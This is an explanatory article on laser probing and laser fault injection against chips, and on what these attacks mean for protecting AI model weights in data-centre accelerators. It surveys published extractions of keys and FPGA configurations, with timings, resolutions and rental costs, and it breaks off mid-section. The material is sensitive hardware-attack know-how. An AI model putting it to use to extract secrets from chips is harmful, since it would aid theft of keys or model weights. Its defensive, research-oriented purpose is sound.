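# Laser probing and laser fault attacks on chips, and what they mean for protecting AI model weights

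## What are laser attacks on chips, and why do they matter for AI model weights?

A laser attack on a chip uses focused light either to learn what a circuit is doing or to make it malfunction. Silicon lets near-infrared light through, so someone who can reach the bare back of a chip can shine a laser onto its transistors without touching them. In laser probing, the attacker reads electrical activity from the light that the transistors reflect. In laser fault injection, the light makes the circuit compute or store a wrong value. Chip makers built the instruments to find defects in their own products, and security researchers later used them on chips that hold secrets, mostly cryptographic keys.

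AI developers now have a different kind of secret to protect, the weights, which are the numbers that define a large AI model. These sit in specialised processors in data centres, and rival states have strong reasons to want them. Whether a laser could help steal them depends a good deal on what the numbers are and where the hardware keeps them while the model runs.

### Weights and activations

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions on big grids of numbers. Most of these numbers are the model's weights. Training sets them through a very large number of small adjustments, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

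Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes for one input. The first layer receives a user's question as numbers, combines them with its weights, and passes the result to the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces the answer. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every user, activations are new for every request, and most are no longer needed a moment later. They can still be sensitive, because they derive from what somebody typed. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on AI chips, lists both the developer's parameters and the user's private input, such as health information, among the things an attacker may want from the hardware.

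The weights matter most to a thief because a copy of them is very nearly a copy of the model. The thief also needs enough computing power to run the model and its architecture (the layout of its layers), which may be possible to work out from the structure of the weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, compared a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 with a running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief pays only the running cost and can use the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

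### Inside an accelerator package

Large models run on accelerators, processors that do many simple calculations at once. Most are GPUs, which developed from graphics chips. Each accelerator is a package that looks like one large chip from outside but holds many separate pieces of silicon, called dies. One or more big dies do the arithmetic. Next to them are stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold most of the weights while the model is in use. The processor and memory share an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that carries signals between them. The interposer rests on a larger substrate, which connects the package to the circuit board. A metal lid usually covers the top to spread heat, and a cooler presses down on the lid.

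In *Trends and Infrastructure for AI*, the analyst Vardaman (2025) found variants of this design across the industry, including at NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Microsoft. NVIDIA's Blackwell package measures 70 by 76 millimetres. AMD's MI300 adds a layer of four dies between the computing dies and the interposer.

According to NVIDIA's July 2026 description, its newer Rubin processor has two computing dies in one package that work as a single processor with 336 billion transistors. The memory holds up to 288 gigabytes and can deliver up to 22 terabytes a second, enough to read its entire contents about 76 times a second. Pictures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* show eight memory stacks per package and large aluminium heat spreaders covering the finished packages.

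The largest models don't fit in even that much memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would need at least four Rubin packages. A frontier model in service therefore has its weights split across several packages.

The cooler also matters because laser probing reads chips while they are switched on. A processor under full load needs its cooler, which covers the same face of the package that a laser would have to enter. Vardaman put the heat output of one Blackwell processor at 1,000 watts, about that of a small electric heater. The trade publication I-Connect007 reported that air cooling reaches its practical limit at this level and makers turn to cold plates, which are metal blocks with liquid running through them.

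### Why encryption stops short of the arithmetic

Operators can encrypt weights in storage and when sending them over a network, and a thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it without the key. But a circuit needs the actual weight to multiply it by an activation, because an encrypted one would normally give a meaningless product. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature in 2025 for the scale and speed that AI services require. The hardware therefore has to decrypt the weights somewhere.

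Confidential computing limits where model weights exist in readable form. It uses hardware that isolates data in use, even from the machine's own operating system, and can prove to a remote party that the isolation is active and the expected code is running. Some accelerators support this directly. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the accelerator receives encrypted weights, decrypts them itself, keeps the decrypted weights only in its private memory, and encrypts its output before sending it. A dishonest administrator or someone who hacks the server gets nothing readable, but the readable weights still exist inside the accelerator's package.

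According to *CloakLM* (2026), a study of theft from GPU memory, an AI service loads its weights into HBM at start-up, keeps them there for as long as it runs, and reads them repeatedly in a predictable order. An eavesdropper inside the package would therefore not need to catch a brief moment of decryption.

Vendors differ in how much of the chip package they protect. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for Security Level 5, a proposed level of protection against the most capable state attackers. It notes that the threat models of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks, and it calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and the memory where data is unencrypted. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and a budget of up to a billion dollars. Such an attacker could afford a laser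 microscope, which is one reason a technique from specialist laboratories is relevant to protecting model weights.

### Where lasers fit among physical attacks

Security researchers sort physical attacks by how deeply the attacker has to cut into the chip. In *Semi-Invasive Attacks* (October 2001), the Cambridge researcher Skorobogatov described the two existing categories and added a third between them.

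Non-invasive attacks leave the package closed. The attacker measures the chip's power draw or radio emissions and infers the data from that, or disturbs the chip through its power supply or clock signal. Skorobogatov thought these attacks particularly dangerous because the owner may never notice them and because they are cheap to repeat. They have already worked against AI hardware. *Kraken* (2026), a study of electromagnetic attacks on neural networks, lists earlier successes against microcontrollers, reconfigurable chips and GPUs. But a GPU does many calculations at once, and as Lee and colleagues point out, an observer measuring from outside often gets only aggregate features of the work and cannot follow single operations.

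Invasive attacks are at the other extreme. The attacker opens the package, removes at least part of the protective coating over the circuit, and either puts fine needles on individual wires or uses a focused ion beam to cut and reroute them. This can let the attacker read chosen signals directly, but it takes hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory, requires highly qualified people and destroys the package.

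Laser attacks are semi-invasive, a category Skorobogatov introduced for attacks that open the chip's package but leave the circuit intact. The attacker uses light, X-rays or electromagnetic fields and makes no electrical contact with the internal wiring. Semi-invasive attacks are harder than measuring from outside, but they take less time than invasive attacks and use much cheaper equipment. The advantage of a laser attack is that the attacker can examine one small spot while the chip keeps running, whereas a power measurement covers the whole chip at once. The drawback is that someone has to open the package first, and an opened package is much easier to notice than a measurement taken from outside.

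Laser probing threatens confidentiality directly because it reads the data itself. Fault injection returns no data on its own, and its most obvious use against AI is sabotage. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to a network's parameters dramatically changed its predictions. Fault injection can still help with theft, because a well-placed error may switch off a protection. *Is Backside the New Backdoor in Modern SoCs?*, a 2019 survey of optical attacks by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, cites earlier work that exposed stored keys by attacking a memory's control circuits as well as its cells.

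### A tool from failure analysis

Laser probing began as a tool for failure analysis, the work of tracing defects in chips. When a new processor malfunctions, its makers need to know how the voltage changes at particular points inside it. This became harder in the 1990s, as chips gained more layers of metal wiring on their front side, which hid the transistors underneath. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020), a paper on optical attacks, gives this as the reason engineers developed optical methods that work through the back of the chip.

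Packaging was also changing. In older packages, the die commonly lay face up, with thin wires running from its edges. In flip-chip mounting, the maker turns the die over so that the wiring faces down and connects to the package through many tiny metal bumps. The backside, which is bare silicon, then faces up towards the lid. Vashistha and colleagues explain that this is useful because heat escapes quickly from the backside and engineers can easily reach it for testing. Accelerators use the same orientation for their processor dies.

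*Laser voltage probe (LVP)*, by Yee, Paniccia and colleagues at Intel (1999), describes an infrared laser instrument that measured voltage waveforms from transistors through the silicon back of flip-chip processors, including processors in packages with several chips. The earlier electron-beam method required engineers to dig trenches and holes into the silicon first. The laser made diagnosis much faster by removing that step.

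The metal layers on the front of a chip, sometimes with a protective mesh among them, block light and so shield the transistors from an optical attack. Vashistha and colleagues observed that the back has no such shield. The manufacturer needs this optical access for debugging, but anyone else who has the chip and a suitable microscope can, at least in principle, use it too.

The same survey listed neural-network weights among the assets a chip may hold, and suggested that an attacker could manipulate them optically. The warning is reasonable, but the best-known laser results concern keys, so whether they extend to weights needs checking. A typical strong key is 256 bits long, and a terabyte of weights is about 31 billion times as much data. Some targets are smaller. *Kraken* describes a company that adapts an openly available model by changing only a small share of its weights, so only that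 share is secret. If a company trains a frontier model from scratch, all the weights are secret.

The attacker's circumstances also differ. An attacker who buys a chip on the open market can open it in private, run it as often as necessary and ruin a few in the process. An accelerator in a data centre belongs to someone else, sits in a guarded building, runs under a liquid-cooled plate and holds only part of the model. People who worry about weight theft are extrapolating from small secrets in chips the attacker owns to very large secrets in machines the attacker does not control, and it is unclear how much of the method would still work there.

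## How does a laser read or disturb a working circuit?

A laser's effect on a chip depends first on its wavelength. Light comes in packets called photons, which carry less energy at longer wavelengths. Silicon readily absorbs a photon only if it has enough energy to free an electron. This threshold, the band gap, is 1.12 electronvolts, equivalent to a wavelength of about 1.1 micrometres (µm), in the near infrared. Light of longer wavelength passes through silicon roughly as visible light passes through glass, and its main side effect is heating. Light of shorter wavelength frees electrons, which can cause errors in the circuit. Attackers therefore generally use wavelengths above 1.1 µm to read a chip and shorter ones to disturb it.

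### Why reflected light carries a signal

A transistor is a switch controlled by a terminal called the gate. A voltage on the gate draws mobile charge into a thin channel underneath, which lets current flow between the transistor's two ends, the source and the drain. A transistor that is on therefore has more mobile charge in its channel than one that is off, and this charge changes how the silicon bends and absorbs light.

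The change in refractive index, the number that describes how strongly a material bends light, is small. Soref and Bennett (1987), in *Electrooptical Effects in Silicon*, derived it from measurements of how much light silicon absorbs at different charge densities. In their calculation, removing 10¹⁸ mobile positive charges from each cubic centimetre raised the index by about 0.0015 at a wavelength of 1.3 µm, or roughly 0.04% of silicon's normal index of about 3.5. The effect grew with approximately the square of the wavelength.

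In laser probing, the beam passes through regions where the charge changes and reflects off the transistors and the metal behind them. The returning beam gets very slightly brighter or dimmer as a transistor switches, and a detector turns this variation into an electrical signal. According to *On Optical Attacks Making Logic Obfuscation Fragile*, the method can follow changes over tens or hundreds of picoseconds (trillionths of a second), which is fast enough for modern processors.

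Engineers used the technique for years without a good account of it, interpreting the signals largely from experience. Kindereit, Woods and colleagues then traced the signal to its sources in the transistor and built a physical model of it in *Quantitative Investigation of Laser Beam Modulation in Electrically Active Devices* (2007).

### Four kinds of reading

The same laser microscope can give different information depending on what the circuit is doing and how the operator processes the signal. The table lists the four main techniques. Three measure reflected light, and the fourth, thermal laser stimulation, measures electric current.

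| Technique | What it reveals | What it requires of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform probing (laser voltage probing or electro-optical probing) | How the voltage at one point changes over time | The same operation many times over, with a timing reference |
| Frequency mapping (laser voltage imaging or electro-optical frequency mapping) | Which spots in an area switch at a chosen frequency | Regular switching at a known frequency |
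| Laser logic state imaging | Which transistors are on, and so which bits the circuit holds | A halted clock, intact data and a supply voltage that the operator can vary |
| Thermal laser stimulation | The bits in memory cells | Intact data and a very quiet power supply |

Each technique has two names, but the principle is the same. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* explains that the "laser voltage" names are usually used for methods with a coherent light source, whose waves are in step, and the "electro-optical" names for methods with an incoherent one.

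In waveform probing, the beam rests on one point, and the detector's output follows the voltage there. This is the closest optical equivalent to putting a needle on a wire. Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2024), a magazine for engineers who trace chip defects, describes it as their standard probing method. It can show the sequence of bits passing that one point, but noise normally hides the signal from a single pass of the sequence.

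Frequency mapping scans the beam across an area and filters the reflected signal to keep one frequency. The resulting image highlights everything that switches at that frequency. Rahman and Asadi's *Optical Analysis of Integrated Circuits* gives an example with registers, which hold bits from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. The clock runs at 5 megahertz and the data alternate with every tick, so the data repeat at 2.5 megahertz. An image at 5 megahertz shows the circuits that distribute the clock, and an image at 2.5 megahertz shows the registers.

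Maps like this are mostly useful for finding things on a chip, but they can also reveal data. Lavdas and colleagues explain that if a chip repeatedly resets and reloads the same secret, registers that receive a 1 switch each time, while those that receive a 0 stay still. One image can then show many bits, whereas waveform probing would need a separate measurement for each. This only works if the secret is reloaded at a regular rate.

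Laser logic state imaging can read a bit that stays constant in a register, which neither of the previous techniques can do because they need a signal that varies. The operator halts the clock and creates the variation by making the chip's supply voltage rise and fall slightly at a known frequency. In a transistor that is on, the charge in the channel follows this ripple, and so does the reflected light. A transistor that is off gives little or no signal, so a frequency map at the ripple's frequency shows which transistors are on.

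A typical memory cell keeps its bit in two inverters, each of which feeds its output to the other. Each inverter has two transistors, exactly one of which is on. In a simplified picture of the cell, a 1 lights up two diagonally opposite transistors and a 0 lights up the other two, so the pattern reveals the stored bit.

The main advantage of this technique is that a secret needs to be in a register only once, provided the chip stops at the right moment. But the scan is slow. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* reports about 65 seconds for a block of 16 registers, during which a 100-megahertz clock ticks 6.5 billion times. *Chypothermia* (2026), a study of attacks on halted chips, therefore calls stopping the clock the main requirement for reading stored data this way. Making the supply voltage ripple is also difficult, because circuit boards carry capacitors to smooth out such ripples.

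The technique also has defensive uses. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, used it to look for malicious changes in field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the customer configures after manufacture. They compared an image of a trusted design with a later image of the same area. Changing a single bit in one of the small tables that define the chip's logic visibly changed the image, while two images of an unaltered design showed no clear differences.

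Thermal laser stimulation heats a chip with light that does not free electrons in silicon. Warming one end of a transistor creates a small voltage between its metal contact and its channel, as in a thermocouple. Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, in *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018), explain why the effect of this voltage depends on the stored bit. If the transistor is off, the voltage has no path through it and does nothing. If the transistor is on, the voltage reaches the gate of a transistor in the other half of the memory cell and turns it on very slightly, and a little extra current leaks from the supply to ground. Plotting the supply current against the beam's position gives a map of the cell's state.

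This method requires no clock or computation, but the extra current is so small that other activity on the same supply can easily hide it. Lohrke and colleagues chose a favourable target, a key memory that runs from its own battery while the rest of the chip is off. A processor at full load is a much less favourable target because billions of transistors share its supplies.

### How light causes faults

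A laser can read a circuit without disturbing its logic. In *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024), Deric, Mitard and colleagues used 1.3 µm light, which warmed the spot under the beam but caused no faults.

Light of shorter wavelength can disturb the circuit because its photons have more energy than silicon's band gap. When silicon absorbs one of these photons, an electron comes loose and leaves behind a vacancy, called a hole, that acts like a positive charge. Electric fields inside the transistor pull the electron and the hole apart, creating a current that the circuit's designer did not plan for. According to *A Structure for Protection of Security-Sensitive ICs against Attacks through Silicon Backside* (Amini, 2021), this changes the circuit's internal voltages and currents and how fast its transistors switch. Enough charge in the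 right place flips the circuit's output from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

In ordinary logic, the error fades soon after the light goes off, so it matters only if a register captures the wrong value first. But in a memory cell, the two inverters can settle into the opposite state and keep the wrong bit until the chip writes a new one.

Such light can reach the transistors from the back, even though silicon absorbs it, because absorption increases gradually around the threshold. Soref and Bennett give an absorption coefficient of 10 per centimetre for undoped silicon at 1.07 µm, so a beam loses only about a tenth of its strength over a tenth of a millimetre. Enough light gets through to create charge at the transistors.

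*SoK* (2025), an introductory survey of fault attacks, compares laser fault injection to making an artificial cosmic ray. It dates the first such attack to 2002, when researchers caused random faults with a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer. It also cites a million-dollar X-ray beam that targeted a single transistor. A sudden change in a chip's supply voltage or clock often affects the whole system, but a laser can act on a small chosen area, and several studies have changed single bits this way. Success depends on the light's strength and duration.

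An attacker can use a fault to extract data by defeating a protection, such as the check on whether a user may read a chip's memory. *NonSense* (2026), a study of tamper sensors in FPGAs, notes that faults may let attackers skip certain steps, reach protected states, and then obtain keys or privileged access.

Cryptography offers a subtler way, which is to compare a correct answer with a faulty one. The textbook case concerns RSA, a signature system that relies on the difficulty of splitting a large public number N into its two secret prime factors, p and q. To save time, many devices calculate a signature in two halves, one using remainders after division by p and the other using remainders after division by q, and then combine them. Suppose a fault spoils only the half that uses q. The correct signature S and the faulty signature S′ then leave the same remainder when divided by p, but different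 remainders when divided by q. So S − S′ is a multiple of p and not of q, and

gcd(S − S′, N) = p,

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds almost instantly even for very large numbers. A single error has given away the whole private key, and the attacker never had to observe p or q directly. This works because of the particular algebra of RSA. A fault in some other calculation may reveal much less.

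### How small a structure can a laser resolve?

Light cannot form an arbitrarily sharp image. Rahman and Asadi give the usual approximation for the smallest distance R at which two points still look separate:

R ≈ λ / (2 NA)

Here λ is the wavelength and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In air, NA is always below 1. The sharpest lens available to Deric and colleagues had an NA of 0.86, so the limit with 1.3 µm light was 1.3 / (2 × 0.86), or about 0.76 µm. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) uses a stricter version of the formula, with 0.61 in place of one half, which would give 0.92 µm.

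Deric and colleagues examined a chip made with a "16 nm" process. The blur of 0.76 µm (760 nm) is nearly fifty times that figure, but this ratio doesn't show whether the laser can read anything useful. Krachenfels and colleagues point out that the name of a process gives neither the smallest size of a transistor nor the usual distance between transistors. The blur is better compared with the structure that holds or carries the bit.

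That structure can be quite large. In *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*, the resolution was about 1 µm and the chip came from a 60 nm process, but the area from which the experimenters read one register measured about 7 by 9 µm. The attacker also doesn't need a picture of every transistor in the register, because it holds either a 0 or a 1 and the two states only have to produce different blurred images.

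Scanning also helps because the beam moves in steps much smaller than its own width, so it covers each transistor many times from slightly different positions. The beam is brightest in the middle, so a transistor at the centre of the spot contributes more than one at the edge. The mixture of signals therefore changes as the beam moves, which gives information about structures smaller than the spot. Krachenfels and colleagues could tell different configurations apart on a 20 nm FPGA with a beam about 1 µm wide, although the resolution seemed insufficient to work out the exact configuration by eye.

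Waveform probing is more sensitive to spot size and drift. When the spot covers several transistors that switch independently, the detector records a mixture of their signals, which may be hard to separate. On advanced chips, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis, slight drift in the system can make waveforms from the same target look significantly different from one attempt to the next.

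A solid immersion lens sits directly on the silicon and improves resolution by using silicon's high refractive index. Rahman and Asadi put the theoretical limit at around 150 nm for light with a wavelength of 1 µm, and the other papers give 200 to 250 nm for real instruments. Krachenfels and colleagues report that Intel engineers have used logic state imaging on single inverters in a 14 nm test chip. Visible light would give even finer resolution, but silicon absorbs it strongly, and the absorbed light creates charge that can disturb the circuit.

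*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* argues that on newer chips, from 7 nm downwards, individual gates become very difficult to see, even with an immersion lens. This is compatible with the results on older chips, because seeing a single gate is harder than recognising a pattern produced by a group of gates. But as transistors get closer together, more of them fall under one laser spot, and the patterns should become harder to tell apart. Some manufacturers are also preparing to move power wiring to the back of the chip, where the metal would block the light.

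### Why waveform probing needs repetition

The signal from one switching transistor is usually much weaker than the noise around it. Engineers deal with this by integration, which means averaging many repeats of the same signal. The signal is the same each time and survives the averaging, while random noise is sometimes positive and sometimes negative and partly cancels. If one measurement has noise of size σ, the average of N independent measurements has noise of

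σ / √N.

A hundred repeats therefore reduce the noise tenfold, and ten thousand reduce it a hundredfold. If the signal is a hundredth the size of the noise and the attacker wants it to be ten times the size of the noise, the noise has to shrink by a factor of a thousand, which takes a million repeats. That takes one second if the operation lasts a microsecond and runs in a continuous loop, but over 2,700 years if the chip performs it once a day.

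Real measurements can improve more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. Deric and colleagues compared waveforms after 5 and after 100 integrations, a twentyfold increase that should improve the signal-to-noise ratio 4.5-fold under the rule. The ratio rose from 11.2 to 34.1 for a large transistor that drives a connection between dies, and only from 9.5 to 12.3 for an ordinary register. They do not explain the shortfall. One plausible reason is that averaging removes only random noise, so interference from a neighbouring transistor that switches the same way on every pass remains.

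Averaging also needs a timing reference, a signal that marks the same moment in every repeat. Without one, the repeats are misaligned and the waveform blurs. The data must also stay the same across repeats. If a wire carries a 1 in half of them and a 0 in the other half, the average lies in the middle and doesn't reveal the value in any single run. Randomising data inside a chip can therefore defeat waveform probing, and model weights, which stay fixed, are in principle a better target than activations.

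The attacker does not always have to arrange the repetition. *Leakback CRC*, a study of AMD's FPGAs, exploited a reliability feature that periodically reads the chip's configuration memory to find bits flipped by radiation. Each check exposed the same confidential data to the laser again.

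## What have researchers extracted from chips with lasers?

Researchers have used lasers to recover encryption keys, protected memory contents and the configurations of programmable chips. They mostly targeted microcontrollers, security chips and FPGAs, which they had on their own bench and could run as they liked. The experiments differ in how much the researchers had to know beforehand and in whether the secret belonged to a real product or was one they had put there themselves.

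### Changing bits with light

Sergei Skorobogatov and Ross Anderson at Cambridge ran the flashgun experiment of 2002. In *Optical Fault Induction Attacks*, they reported that they could set or clear any bit in a common microcontroller's 68-byte working memory by lighting the right transistor. They had opened the chip and loaded their own test program, so they could read the memory back and see what had changed. They extracted no secret, but they showed that precise faults didn't require expensive equipment.

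In the same year, the two also worked with David Samyde and Jean-Jacques Quisquater on using light to read memory. Lohrke and colleagues point out that such early attacks worked on microcontrollers with large transistors, some made with a 900 nm process. The light also entered through the front of the chip, where a modern chip's metal layers would block it.

Fault attacks later succeeded against commercial security chips. In *Black-Box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory* (2020), Olivier Hériveaux of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, attacked Microchip's ATECC508A. This chip stores secrets for other devices in slots of 36 to 416 bytes and blocks reads of the protected ones. Hériveaux had no inside knowledge of its design, but a single well-placed fault bypassed the permission check, and the chip then output the protected data. A year later he broke its successor,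 the ATECC608A, which required two faults in the same run.

The size of the secret hardly matters in an attack like this, because the chip itself reads out the data. But the chip must have a command that can output the secret. Many FPGAs have no such command for their key memory, so an attacker has to observe the key where it is stored or used.

### From a test design to a commercial product

Laser voltage probing entered security research in 2016 with *No Place to Hide*, in which Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues probed a circuit of their own design on a commercial 60 nm FPGA. The circuit used a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a number from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. The chip stores only an encrypted key and combines it with the PUF's number to get the working key. Because no usable key is in memory while the chip is off, FPGA makers expected PUFs to make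 attacks through the back of the chip harder.

The team read the encrypted key, the PUF's number and the working key, each only 8 bits long, from frequency maps made while the chip repeatedly reset itself and reran the calculation. In a second version of the circuit, the bits moved one at a time through a row of registers, and the team read the whole key at a single point. They averaged 100,000 repeats, the fewest their instrument's software allowed. The bits were easy to tell apart, so fewer repeats would probably have been enough.

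They also measured one of the oscillators from which the PUF derives its number. Raising the laser's power shifted the oscillator's frequency by about 0.15%. PUF designers had hoped that tampering would change the number and so destroy the key. Lohrke and colleagues argued that a shift like this would not protect the key, because the attacker only needs to know which of two oscillators is faster and can measure both under the same conditions.

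The test conditions favoured the attack, because the researchers had designed the circuit, knew where its registers were, and supplied its clock and reset signals. They said their main assumption was that the attacker knows roughly where the key is. If a designer scrambles the order of the registers, an attacker may read every bit without knowing what order the bits go in.

Many commercial chips have similar rows of registers, called scan chains, which let manufacturers shift out the registers' contents one after another during factory testing. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Kiyan and colleagues (2024) extracted sensitive data by probing scan chains optically. Because a scan chain can move the contents of many registers past one point, an attacker can read them there instead of finding and probing each register separately.

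The 2016 experiment left open whether laser probing would work on a real product whose design the attackers did not know. Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017) tested this on a 28 nm FPGA in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*. This type of FPGA loses its circuit configuration when it loses power and reloads it at every start from a configuration file, or bitstream. The file often contains a company's valuable design, so it is stored encrypted in a separate memory chip, and the FPGA decrypts it internally. The team did not need the decryption key because they read the data after the chip had decrypted it.

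The optical work and the reverse engineering of the relevant circuits took less than ten working days. *Bitstream Encryption Vulnerabilities* (Pretterhofer, 2021) reports that collecting the raw data took 43 minutes of that time. The researchers did not have to open the package or thin the silicon, because the package left the back of the silicon exposed. They succeeded with a resolution of about 1 µm, which is strong evidence that a small process node alone does not protect a chip.

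A full configuration file for this model has about 24 million bits, far more than any key. Attacking such a large target was feasible because the chip moves the whole file through a narrow internal connection and decrypts the same file at every start, so an attacker who controls the power can repeat the process as often as necessary. Newer chips from the same maker can limit the number of restarts, which Lohrke and colleagues considered an effective obstacle to this kind of probing.

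Attackers could also get these files without a laser. Pretterhofer describes a 2020 attack on the same chip family that exploited a weakness in the encryption scheme, needed no microscope, and took three to four hours per file. The optical attack matters more for chips without such a flaw, because better encryption does not protect data that the chip has already decrypted.

Work on this family continued in 2026 with *Leakback CRC*, the attack on the feature that repeatedly checks the configuration for flipped bits. It reconstructed the full netlist, which lists a circuit's components and their connections. It could not recover data that change while the circuit runs, because the feature does not check those. A different team reported the same weakness to the manufacturer, according to AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026).

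In September 2026, AMD published another bulletin, on a port through which a running FPGA can replace part of its own circuit. Some customers decrypt the files for these partial updates with a circuit of their own, and Antonio Saavedra showed that the decrypted data could leak optically as it passes through the port. In both cases AMD considered the attack outside the threat model for these chips. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) advises customers to "treat physical possession of the device as out-of-scope" for the confidentiality of the configuration.

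### A key in a chip that is switched off

In 2018, Lohrke and colleagues used thermal laser stimulation to recover the 256-bit key that protects the configuration file of a 20 nm FPGA made by Xilinx, now part of AMD. This was the first of these results to involve a full-length key in a recent commercial chip. The researchers read the key from its battery-powered memory while the rest of the chip was off, so the manufacturer's defences against power measurements and its limits on restarts were inactive.

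Finding the memory and working out which cell held which bit took about seven hours. After that, extracting a key took less than 15 minutes. The team tested five random keys, plus one of all zeros and one of all ones, and their software recovered every bit. They assumed the attacker has a practice chip of the same model, loads chosen keys into it, and moves to the real target only once the method works.

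The experiment required less resolution than one might expect for a 20 nm chip, because the cells of the key memory were unusually large. Each measured about 2.8 by 3.1 µm, whereas an ordinary memory cell in such a process measures roughly 0.3 by 0.3 µm, about a hundredth of the area. The designers probably made the cells large for reliability and long battery life. The team expected their method to work on cells down to about 2 µm across, or about 0.5 µm with a recent immersion lens. By that estimate, ordinary memory in the same chip would have been too small to read even with that lens.

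Xilinx also let customers store the key in encrypted form. An attacker who read the encrypted key couldn't use it to decrypt the configuration file and study the design. But the attacker could clone the product by copying the encrypted key and the file to another chip, because all chips in the family shared the secret that unlocks the key. Designs that checked a chip's individual identity could prevent this. The researchers told Xilinx about the weakness in December 2017.

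Their paper is also one of the best public sources on cost. They estimated that an attacker could rent the complete setup, with an operator, for $300 an hour. At that rate, seven hours of development would cost $2,100 and each further key about $75, or twice as much if half the rented time is wasted. A specialised microscope costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, but the team thought a simpler system good enough for this attack would cost tens of thousands. A small company or a criminal group could afford these prices, so equipment cost alone offers little protection.

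### How a snapshot defeats masking

Designers had a strong defence against attacks that rely on repeated measurements. Masking splits every sensitive bit *x* into several shares,

x = x₀ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ … ⊕ x_d,

where ⊕, the exclusive-or operation, gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. The chip picks all but one of the shares at random and chooses the last so that the equation holds. It calculates only with the shares and draws new random values for every run. Someone who sees all the shares but one learns nothing about *x*, because the missing share could equally well be 0 or 1. The fresh random values also defeat waveform probing.

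Cryptographers gave this defence a mathematical basis in the probing model, which assumes an attacker can observe at most *t* wires in a given period, such as one clock cycle. If a suitable design uses at least *t* + 1 shares, those observations provably reveal nothing. The limit seemed realistic because the most advanced needle station on the market had eight needles, according to *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*. An attacker who measures power consumption also needs exponentially more measurements as the number of shares grows.

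Laser logic state imaging removes the limit. Once the clock stops, the shares stay in their registers, and the attacker can scan the registers one by one for as long as they like. This is equivalent to placing a separate probe on every register in the same clock tick. The attack needs only one run, so using new random values in the next run doesn't prevent it.

In the experiment, Krachenfels and colleagues put a published, masked design for the AES cipher on the same 60 nm FPGA model as in 2016. With three shares, the 128-bit key occupied 384 registers, and the scan took about 65 minutes. With five shares it occupied 640 registers and took about 108 minutes. They recovered every bit correctly. For the first byte of the three-share version, the registers held

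10100110 ⊕ 00101000 ⊕ 00111001 = 10110111,

and the result on the right is the first byte of the key. At $300 an hour, the two scans would cost $325 and $540. Each additional share therefore added about 22 minutes and a little over $100, where the designers had counted on exponential growth.

The researchers again set up conditions that favored the attack. They placed the key registers at known positions, supplied the clock from outside so they could stop it at the right cycle, and mounted the chip on their own board to control its supply voltage. They acknowledged that a clock generated inside the chip would make the attack harder.

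In a second experiment, the team did not assume that the registers' positions were known. They scanned all 720 registers of a two-share design at 12 successive ticks, which took 24 hours and would cost $7,200 in rental. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a large set of logical conditions, then identified the registers and found the key in under two hours. To write those conditions, the researchers still had to know how the design processed its data at each tick.

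The theorem still holds for an attacker with *t* fixed probes, and the researchers noted that their attack fits only partly into the model, which assumes that the probes do not move during a period. But *t* is a poor measure of a laser attacker's effort, which depends on the area to scan, the resolution and whether the attacker can keep the chip still.

### Reading a chip without a map

Finding the secret on the chip had taken much of the skilled work in these attacks. Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues (2021) replaced most of that work with machine learning in *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks*. They loaded hundreds of random keys onto a practice chip, one at a time, took a laser image for each, and trained a neural network to predict the key's bits from the images. The network learned where the bits were and what a 0 and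 a 1 looked like without being told.

They tried this on three targets: the 256-bit key memory of the 20 nm Xilinx chip, a 512-bit key in the memory of a 180 nm microcontroller, and a group of 16 registers on the 60 nm FPGA. They reported high accuracy on all three. The Xilinx memory was the easiest. About 100 images were enough, and recording them would take less than three and a half hours.

The microcontroller took much longer to attack. The key was only a small part of its 8,192-bit memory. The team recorded images for about 94 hours with the rest of the memory set to zero, and for about 178 hours with random data there. At the rental price above, that would cost roughly $28,000 and $53,000. Automation reduces the need for expertise but requires more microscope time, and the attack costs more when other data stored around the secret also changes.

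It is also uncertain whether the method would work on a victim's chip. The team tested the network on images it had not seen during training, but those images came from the practice chip. They expected differences between individual chips to matter less than the noise they had already dealt with. That is plausible for chips from the same production line, but they did not test it.

### Stopping a clock from outside

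Secure chips still had two defences against attacks on stored bits. They usually generate their clock internally, and they may erase their secrets if somebody interferes. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Khalaj Monfared and colleagues (2025) got around both defences on 28 nm AMD FPGAs. They rapidly lowered the supply voltage to a level at which transistors no longer switch but memory cells keep their contents. This stops the clock whether it is generated inside or outside the chip.

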